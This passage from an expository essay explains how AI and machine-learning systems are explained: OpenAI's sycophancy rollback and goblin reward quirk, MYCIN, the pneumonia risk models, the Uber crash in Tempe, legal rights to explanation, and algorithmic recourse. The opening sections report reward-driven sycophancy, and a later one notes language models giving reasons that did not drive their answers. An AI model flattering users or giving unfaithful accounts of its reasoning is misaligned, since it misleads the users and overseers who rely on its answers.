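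OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses.

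This is a plausible training cause, and it suggests what to change next time. But OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The account does not describe retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the claim directly. Withdrawing the update showed that something in it was responsible, but not which part.

The account also leaves out what changed inside the model. The new version might have represented what each user wanted to hear and adjusted its answer to fit. It might instead have become warmer towards everyone, or less likely to express disagreement at all. The same reward could have led to any of these changes, and they would require different tests. For example, a model that had only become warmer might still correct a false claim about arithmetic, while one that avoided disagreement might not.

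Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly "off" before its release. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that OpenAI's methods had given it little insight into what it was changing inside the model, and that better tools might have found the source of the testers' unease before the release. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in the argument, and it does not demonstrate that they would have caught the problem.

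OpenAI had better evidence a year later, when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over those without either word in 76.2% of the data sets. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the models' own responses as training data.

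These measurements make the reward a much better supported cause than the thumbs-up ratings, although OpenAI again does not report retraining a model with only that reward removed. The measurements also do not identify the internal states that made a model write "goblin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become suspiciously common, so the models had probably learned something broader than a tendency to use one word, but OpenAI's account does not establish what.

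## Documented cases in which the two explanations part

OpenAI could say more about what in training had led to the goblins than about what was happening inside its models. By contrast, MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, could list the steps of its reasoning but held almost no information about why those steps were medically sound.

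### A rule about children and tetracycline

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. If MYCIN ruled out tetracycline for a five-year-old, the complete internal explanation was that the patient was under 8 and the rule excluded the drug at that age.

The rule does not include the reason for it. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sets out the missing steps:

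1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. So the doctor should not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule goes straight from the first step to the last, omitting steps that are partly chemistry and partly a judgment about how much people mind having blackened permanent teeth. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and wrote an essay that April about why this rule was so hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

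MYCIN had a command called WHY, which always meant "Why do you want this information?" For example, if the program prompted the user to enter whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, typing WHY displayed an explanation that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Typing WHY again displayed the next goal, finding out whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and a third WHY displayed the goal of identifying the organisms behind the infection. Randy Davis, who developed the command, pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of why-question.

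Tetracycline is harmful to children under 8 because their teeth are still developing, and age is only a sign of this. Someone who mistook the rule against giving it to them for the medical reason would think that age itself made the drug harmful. If a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work, a cure would be well worth discoloured teeth, but a doctor who knew only the rule could not make that comparison.

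Clancey found that GUIDON, a program he was building to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students, could not justify the rules it taught. Students could also have learned something false by watching MYCIN work. A doctor might consider bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis because it seemed more urgent. MYCIN might do the same, but only because it tried the relevant rules in numerical order, and the numbers depended only on when someone had entered each rule. The numbering correctly explained the order but gave no medical reason for it, so a student looking for one would have had to invent it.

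Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. A false explanation can still help people remember a sound rule. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists later discredited this explanation, but low glucose is still a useful sign.

Clancey describes a later program that added explanations from outside MYCIN to its 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by restating the rules as steps in the course of an infection. One rule linked alcoholism to a particular bacterium. The added explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. These explanations did not change how MYCIN reached a diagnosis, and Clancey doubted that they should. Doctors can't observe many of the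 steps directly, and they often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it.

By 1993 Clancey no longer thought such justifications objectively proved a rule correct. He preferred to call them design rationales, which people should revise as they learn how a model falls short in use. This description fits the judgment that discoloured teeth are a good enough reason to avoid the drug better than it fits the chemistry, because the judgment depends on the alternatives and the discolouration does not.

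### Asthma and pneumonia

The doctors who wrote MYCIN's rules could leave out their reasons and the rules could still be sound, but a program that learns from records can learn a rule that fits them well and would be dangerous to follow.

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. That rule, applied to a patient whose records listed asthma, explains how the program reached a low risk score, but not why these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very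 effective.

Some invented numbers show what could have gone wrong. Say that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, which is close to the rate in the records Caruana and colleagues used. Of the patients with asthma, 90% receive intensive care and 5% of those die, while 20% of those without intensive care die. Assume also that the two groups were equally ill to begin with. Then:

- *P*(death, given asthma) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065
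- *P*(death, given asthma and do(no intensive care)) = 0.2

A model trained on these records would correctly put the risk for asthma patients at 6.5%, well below average. If the hospital then sent them home because of their low scores, their risk would rise to 20% and the prediction would no longer be accurate.

Intensive care was a cause of the fact because it kept patients alive. It was also a training cause, because the program learned its rule from their survival. But it was not one of the 46 features in the data Caruana and colleagues used, so a list of the inputs that mattered could not have included it.

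The researchers learned about it by asking doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's summary of a talk by Caruana, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors said that most patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital or intensive care, and had probably also noticed their breathing problems sooner. Their opinion doesn't show how much each of these two causes contributed. A trial that randomly assigned patients to different levels of care could show this, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care for such a purpose is usually unethical.

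The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of records, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, a network gave the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided to use logistic regression on patients instead of the networks. They were sure the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive prompt treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could correct this by changing a single weight.

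Caruana and colleagues later returned to records of 14,199 patients from the project with a type of model that is easier to read than a neural network and more flexible than logistic regression:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *y* is whether the patient died, and *g* converts the probability of death into a score that the model computes by adding terms. Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* covers a pair of features. Doctors can inspect every curve and redraw any that seem dangerous. On these records, the model ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843 on the same measure). It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor could set that term to zero. The edited model would probably fit the old records slightly worse, but it would be safer for deciding whom to admit.

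The curves showed other patterns, but not their causes. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before removing the terms from the model. Predicted risk was also lower when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a substance that can build up when the kidneys fail. Doctors seem to skip this test for patients who look healthy, so skipping it for other patients would not lower their risk of death.

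#### Tests that predict a disease

Medical tests caused the same difficulty in a much larger model. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used the records of about 50 million US patients to predict who would be diagnosed with certain conditions within three years. They used SHAP, the package for calculating Shapley values, to find the features that contributed most to the model's predictions. For the lung disease COPD, these included chest X-rays. For heart attacks, they included an assessment of the patient's risk of falling, which may have stood in for old age and frailty. Grout and colleagues warn that SHAP values can't reveal the causes of the outcome itself.

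Grout and colleagues trained this model to predict a first diagnosis of COPD, not the start of the disease. A doctor who suspects lung disease may order an X-ray, and the result may lead to a diagnosis. X-rays may therefore help to cause the diagnosis, although they do not cause COPD. If a hospital stopped taking X-rays, it might record fewer cases of COPD while just as many of its patients had the disease.

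SHAP helped Grout and colleagues find a fault in their data. It showed that drugs for high blood pressure contributed strongly to predictions of high blood pressure, apparently because some patients already had the condition but their records lacked the code for it. The researchers removed these patients and retrained the model. Its score on the ranking measure fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922, because these patients had been easy to classify. The researchers needed an accurate internal explanation here because the problem was in how the model made its predictions.

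Some clinical papers now warn against confusing the two kinds of explanation. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth, based on 7,773 treatment cycles at a Chinese hospital. The woman's age and the quality of the embryos had the largest SHAP values. Under the heading "Interpretability versus causality", the paper warns readers not to take a large value as evidence that changing a feature would change the chance of a birth.

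The paper is less careful when it states that each improvement in an embryo's form raised the predicted chance of a birth. Its five-point scale for embryo quality also depends on how many embryos the doctors transferred. A score of 3 means one high-quality embryo, and a score of 4 means two embryos, only one of which is high-quality. Going from 3 to 4 means adding a poorer embryo rather than improving one, and it barely changed the average SHAP value (0.24 against 0.25). A general warning about causes did not prevent this mistake about what the score meant.

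### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes in detail what the software did and separately explains why the crash happened.

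The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
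| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Two features of the design explain most of these predictions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also assigned typical goals to some kinds of object. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, but it gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as stationary. The software might have predicted the crossing if it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it never did. The NTSB notes that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

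At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

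If the software had recognised 2.6 seconds before impact that Herzberg was crossing, it could probably have stopped the car in time without treating the situation as an emergency. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 160 feet from the point of impact. The design allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, building up by 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 140 feet to stop.

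#### The finding of cause

That is an internal explanation of why the car did not brake in time. The NTSB's explanation of the crash starts elsewhere. It gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. Her phone records indicate that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB lists several contributing factors:

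- Uber's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate, it supervised its operators poorly, and it did too little to stop them from becoming complacent about the automation. The NTSB attributes all of this to a poor safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgment.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles adequately.

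The operator's distraction was an external cause. If she had been watching the road, the software would have made the same mistakes until she took over, but she would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its severity. Herzberg's choice of where to cross is harder to classify because it put her in front of the car and also affected the software's predictions, since the software handled pedestrians differently near crosswalks.

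The NTSB also reported that the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are difficult to walk on. The layout may have influenced where Herzberg crossed, but the NTSB did not include it in its statement of probable cause.

The software's errors do not appear in that statement either. The NTSB reasoned that people expect a system under development to fail, so the safety of a test depends on the safeguards that catch the failures. Uber had removed some of these safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had also gone from two operators per car to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB was in effect comparing this test with a well-run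 test of the same imperfect software. An engineer who compared Uber's software with better software would name different causes for the same death.

Treating either account as the whole explanation would have left a danger in place. Repairing only the software's classifications and predictions would have left an inattentive operator as the last protection against its next mistake. If Uber had only replaced the operator, the software would still have discarded an object's history and delayed emergency braking. Uber's new software kept the history of reclassified objects and could brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. Uber also put a second operator back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's own safety systems on.

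Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is useful evidence about the software, although it comes from the company that wrote it. It does not show whether the new supervision would have kept the operator's eyes on the road.

### Cost as a measure of need

The software in Tempe misjudged what was in front of it, but a program can also cause harm when it accurately predicts the wrong target. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill.

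The internal explanation is that the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and it predicted lower costs from the records of Black patients. The outside explanation is that Black patients had less access to care. On average, hospitals and doctors spent $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions.

If care for two equally ill patients will cost $8,000 and $6,200 next year, even an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. If a care programme has only one place, that patient will get it. The second patient's low score correctly forecasts spending, but anyone who takes it as a sign of good health will deny her care because she has already received too little. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers needed to train the algorithm on a measure that better reflected patients'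 health.

#### Social structures as explanations

Smart and Kasirzadeh use this case to argue that some outputs need a *socio-structural explanation*, which cites the social structures around a model. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they take these to include institutions' rules, people's routines, the distribution of resources, and physical things such as buildings and roads. An attribution method applied to the hospital algorithm would probably show, correctly, that past costs mattered most, but it would not show why equally ill patients had different costs.

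In an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because her paper was the best and the teacher allowed only one A. "She wrote an original and thoughtful paper" is not an adequate explanation, because several students might have done so.

Smart and Kasirzadeh also claim that structural explanations suggest remedies that other explanations do not. They imagine a hiring model that ranks men higher for senior jobs. According to an attribution method, one man's ten years of leadership added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2. Auditors find that 40% of the women had gaps in their careers, compared with 10% of the men, and that the gaps often fell at the ages when people have children. The company could respond by limiting the credit for continuous experience, or by having a person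 review any candidate who ranked low mainly because of a gap. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that structural explanations are not useful in every case and require knowledge of sociology that many developers lack.

Someone could object that all this explains society and not the output. The trained hospital algorithm gives identical records the same score, even if one patient's costs are low because she is healthy and another's are low because she could not see a doctor. A fairer society would not change the score this algorithm gives to an unchanged record. In Garfinkel's example, by contrast, if the teacher had allowed ten As, nine more students would have received one for the same papers.

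The objection is right about why the algorithm gave this score to this record, but access to care still affected the score through the record. With better access, the second patient would have had higher costs in her record and so a higher score. Similarly, the debris on the imaginary car's camera affected the car's speed through the represented limit.

The objection also fails for the pattern that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The question "Why do Black patients get lower scores than equally ill white patients?" is about how the scores relate to people's actual health, which is outside the algorithm, so a description of the algorithm alone can't explain why the two diverge. Garfinkel's example also fits the decision about who gets extra care. If places are limited, a patient can miss out because other people scored higher, even though her own score is unchanged.

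Unequal access explains the pattern only in combination with the choice to predict cost. If everyone had equal access to care, cost would be a fairer measure of need. If the developers had used a good measure of health, unequal access would have distorted the predictions less, though probably still somewhat, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses in their records. A hospital can replace the measure without waiting for society to change, so the choice of measure is the more useful cause for it to know about. A government that wants to know why sick people go without treatment needs the explanation about access.

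### How far case reports can take us

Cases like these prove that an accurate account of a system can omit the cause someone most needs to know. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because people seldom write about a model whose most important features are also obvious causes. Grout and colleagues' list of COPD predictors included tobacco dependence as well as X-rays, and smoking does cause the disease. Other cases go unreported because nobody notices them. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern only because they had trained a readable model on the same data as the neural networks.

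The cases are also weak evidence that confusing the two explanations harms people. The pneumonia networks were never used on patients, and Herzberg did not die because someone misread an explanation. The hospital algorithm comes closest, since hospitals used a prediction of cost as if it measured need. But they misunderstood what the score meant, and they could have done so without seeing an explanation of how it was produced.

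Investigators can also test some explanations of a single event much better than others. Engineers can run new software on the sensor recordings from Tempe and see when it would brake. Nobody can repeat that evening with the operator watching the road, so the NTSB could only conclude that she would "likely" have had time to react if she had been.

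## What people affected by a decision are owed

A public agency investigated the crash in Tempe, but nobody investigates when a computer turns down a person's loan application. The applicant has to ask the company for an explanation, and the law determines what the company must tell her. Laws in the EU and the United States already give people a right to some explanations, mostly of how the company reached its decision.

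### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too low. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked the EU's highest court what the company should do in practice.

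The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful. This excludes a general account of how credit scoring works, as well as good reasons for doubting that she would pay if those reasons played no part in her assessment.

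The explanation must also be intelligible. The Court held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, so Lucie's bank could not satisfy the GDPR by sending her SmartCredit's weights. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be appropriate, telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or a supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

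An explanation is meant to let the customer understand the decision and challenge it. For some challenges, a faithful explanation is enough. If she learns that an unpaid debt lowered her score and she never had that debt, she can have the record corrected. But suppose the data are right, and she believes that people with records like hers nearly always pay their phone bills. The explanation then identifies the principle she disagrees with, but it provides no evidence about whether that principle is sound and doesn't show whether she would have failed to pay €10 a month.

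#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. These include systems for assessing credit, as an article on Mondaq notes. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

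Here the organisation has to explain its decision, not the system's output. Suppose a loan officer sees Lucie's score of 550, notices that she has just changed jobs, and refuses her the loan. Even a perfect account of how the network arrived at 550 would leave out the job change, but an explanation under Article 86 should mention both the score and the job change. However, the article does not specify how much the organisation has to explain about the steps inside the system.

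Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. Article 86 may therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

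It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives Article 86 a start date of 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. But in July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment called the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that it kept the general date but postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. One of these sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

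Article 86 was not postponed, so it formally applies now, but the new dates leave unclear whether it covers a bank's systems yet. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems until the classification rules take effect. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The amendment, available on EUR-Lex, also limits the Act's effect on older systems. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect only if they significantly change the systems' design after that. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the amendment means a private bank could keep an old scoring system unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

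BEUC, a consumer organisation, wants official guidelines that would broaden the right in practice. It argues, partly from the Austrian case, that an explanation must enable people to recognise a breach of their other rights, for example because the developers used biased data or did not test the system properly. The explanation would then have to cover how the developers built the system as well as how it reached the decision. Courts have yet to decide whether Article 86 requires this.

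#### Regulation B

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to reach the passing score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives an applicant must be factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. It does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

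A notice that reads "age of automobile" can be lawful and faithful to the model while giving the applicant very little information. She might conclude she should buy a newer car. If the age of a car predicts missed payments only because people with little money drive older cars, spending her savings on a new one could raise her score while making her less able to repay.

The commentary accepts various methods of choosing the principal reasons, and they can produce different reasons. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. Another compares them with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. The numbers below are invented.

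| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of car | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Time at current address | 12 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with all applicants, an applicant lost 15 points on her car and 8 on her address, so her car is listed first. Compared with those who only just passed, she lost 5 on her car and 10 on her address, so her address is listed first. Both lists are correct because they use different comparison groups. For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as interventional Shapley values.

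In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed changes to its rules on discrimination and special credit programmes. The proposal did not concern the reasons lenders must give for a refusal.

### Describing a rule and justifying it

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two obstacles to judging a model. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous or too entangled for anyone to follow. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. The rule in the car example, which takes points away for an old car, is already easy to follow, so better methods of describing models would not make it less puzzling.

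Selbst and Barocas think people usually judge a rule by comparing it with what they already know about the world. For example, nobody needs a defence of the rule that a borrower's income should cover the repayments. But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people did not expect, and people can't judge those patterns this way. A fuller description of the rule won't help, because it doesn't explain why the rule is what it is.

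They therefore ask for a record of how the developers built the model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used, what alternatives they considered and how they tested the result. For the hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, this record would have included the decision to predict cost.

Mittelstadt draws a similar distinction in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, between questions about how a system works or produced an output and questions about how people designed, tested and governed it. He cites six kinds of explanation listed by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute: the rationale for a decision, the data behind it, who is responsible for the system, what its developers did about fairness, what they did about safety and performance, and how its decisions affect people. Regulation B requires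 only part of the rationale.

A company's record of how it developed a lending system does not justify the system's decisions. The company writes the record itself, and it may show only that people with old cars miss more payments, without explaining why. That could be enough for deciding whether to lend, just as a barometer can help forecast a storm without explaining what causes it. But testing the system cannot establish whether it is fair to refuse people for this reason.

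Few applicants could assess such a record, but a regulator could do it for them. At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the philosopher Boris Babic compared this with medicine, where patients take drugs without knowing how they work because they trust the regulation behind them. Babic and the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez agreed that people overvalue explanations of mechanism as a basis for trust.

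#### Reasons as people give them

The philosopher Zerilli takes a more favourable view of simple explanations in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. Critics of explainable AI often argue that its explanations can't justify a decision because they are incomplete or don't match what the network computes. Zerilli replies that we don't apply this standard to people. If a judge passes a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and she wants to rehabilitate him, nobody demands an account of what happened in her brain. Zerilli classes humans with the most complex networks, as systems whose workings nobody can follow step by step.

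Zerilli's argument draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without looking at its code. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, is often good enough for judging whether a decision is justified, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. He accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

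Zerilli disagrees with Selbst and Barocas less than it seems. Zerilli argues against people who want more detail about the mechanism, and Selbst and Barocas also think such detail leaves an important question unanswered. They differ over nonintuitive rules. "The system took owners of old cars to be bad risks and aimed to avoid bad risks" has the form of a reason, and it might track every decision the system makes, but an applicant still wouldn't know whether owners of old cars really are bad risks. We can evaluate the judge's reason because we already know something about remorse. Zerilli's two conditions are therefore most convincing for the rules that Selbst and Barocas consider intuitive.

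The tracking condition must also be demanding. Babic imagines a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. If every prisoner wears orange, this explanation fits every refusal, but a different shirt would not have changed any of them. An explanation should also be right about what happens when someone changes the factor it cites. Without that test, Zerilli's approach would accept fluent reasons that had no influence on the decision, such as those language models sometimes give when a hint has determined their answer.

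### Explanations a person can act on

An applicant who is refused a loan may care less about whether the rule is justified than about what she can do to get the loan. Researchers call this *algorithmic recourse*. The lender needs more than good evidence here, because the applicant has to change something, and the effect of that change depends on what causes what.

Suppose that a person's ability to repay is equal to their income, measured on a simple scale. The lender also looks at savings activity, such as regular deposits, because it normally tracks ability. The equations are:

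- Ability = income
- Savings activity = ability, unless someone changes it directly
- Score = ½ × income + ½ × savings activity

The pass mark is 3. The applicant has 2 for both income and savings activity, so her score is 2 and the lender refuses her.

| Change | Income | Savings activity | Score | Ability to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 (refused) | 2 |
| She moves money between accounts so that only her savings activity rises | 2 | 4 | 3 (accepted) | 2 |
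| She gets a better-paid job | 3 | 3 | 3 (accepted) | 3 |
| Someone changes only the income in her file to 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 (refused) | 2 |
| Someone changes only the income in her file to 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 (accepted) | 2 |

An ordinary counterfactual explanation changes the numbers in the file, as in the last two rows. Using it, the lender would tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 4. This is true of the model if her savings activity stays at 2, but it is wrong as advice. In reality, her savings activity would rise with her income, so an income of 3 would be enough, and she would need to raise her income by half rather than double it.

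#### From changed inputs to actions

In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed to fix this by searching for actions instead of altered inputs. Their method needs a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances. For each possible action, such as raising her income to 3, it answers a counterfactual query like the one about the car crash, keeping whatever is particular to her, such as saving more than most people with her income. It then runs the lender's model on the result. Among the actions that lead to acceptance, it recommends the one that would take her the least effort.

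If raising her income is the only action available, this method correctly recommends an income of 3. But moving money between accounts is probably much easier than finding a better job, so if the method counts that as a possible action, it will recommend raising her savings activity to 4 instead. She would then get the loan with an ability to repay of 2. If repaying it takes an ability of 3, following the advice would leave her with a debt she can't afford.

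Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup addressed this problem in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023). They distinguish *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the real outcome the model is meant to predict. Their method recommends only actions likely to bring about improvement. In the table's example, it would recommend getting a better-paid job but not moving money around. They also show how a lender can design its decisions so that people who improve can expect to be accepted.

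Unlike Tom in the salary experiment, the applicant benefits from a higher score alone, because it gets her the loan. She may therefore have a good reason to want acceptance without improvement, even if the lender does not want to help her get it.

Sometimes she would be right to want it. Suppose another applicant has an income of 3 but keeps her savings in cash, so her recorded savings activity is only 1. Her score is 2 and the lender refuses her, although she could repay the loan. She has nothing to improve, but paying her savings into an account would raise both her savings activity and her score to 3, correcting the lender's mistake. Advice limited to improvement would leave out this option.

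Advice about the proxy may also stop working if many people follow it. Once enough applicants have moved money around, savings activity no longer tracks ability, and a lender that retrains its model will give savings activity less weight. If the new score depended on income alone, the woman with an income of 2 and savings activity of 4 would score 2 and fail when she next applied. With an income of 3, she would still pass. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König et al., 2025) finds that recommendations may become invalid in this way if they involve variables that aren't causes of the outcome, and advises recommending actions only on its causes.

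#### The cost of causal advice

Both methods require causal knowledge that a lender may not have. Suppose income and savings activity have always matched in the lender's records. The equations above would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if careful people both earned more and saved more, and a rise in income had no effect on saving. Then an applicant who followed the advice to raise her income to 3 would still have savings activity of 2. Her score would be 2.5, and the lender would refuse her again. The right advice would have been to raise her income to 4, as in the counterfactual explanation.

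As with weight and heart rate, more records of the same kind would not help the lender tell the two worlds apart. Karimi and colleagues proved in 2020 that without knowing the true equations, nobody can guarantee that recommended actions will succeed. They proposed methods that aim for a high probability of success when some of the causal relationships are known. Improvement requires even more knowledge. The lender has to know what makes people able to repay as well as how its inputs affect one another, but it usually observes repayment only among the people it accepted.

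A lender without this knowledge can still describe its own model accurately. In the example, an applicant passes if her income and savings activity add up to at least 6. This statement is about the output, and it is true in both worlds. The applicant may know better than the lender whether she would save more if she earned more, so she can work out whether she needs an income of 3 or 4. But the statement also reveals that savings activity of 4 would be enough by itself, which is a disadvantage for the lender.

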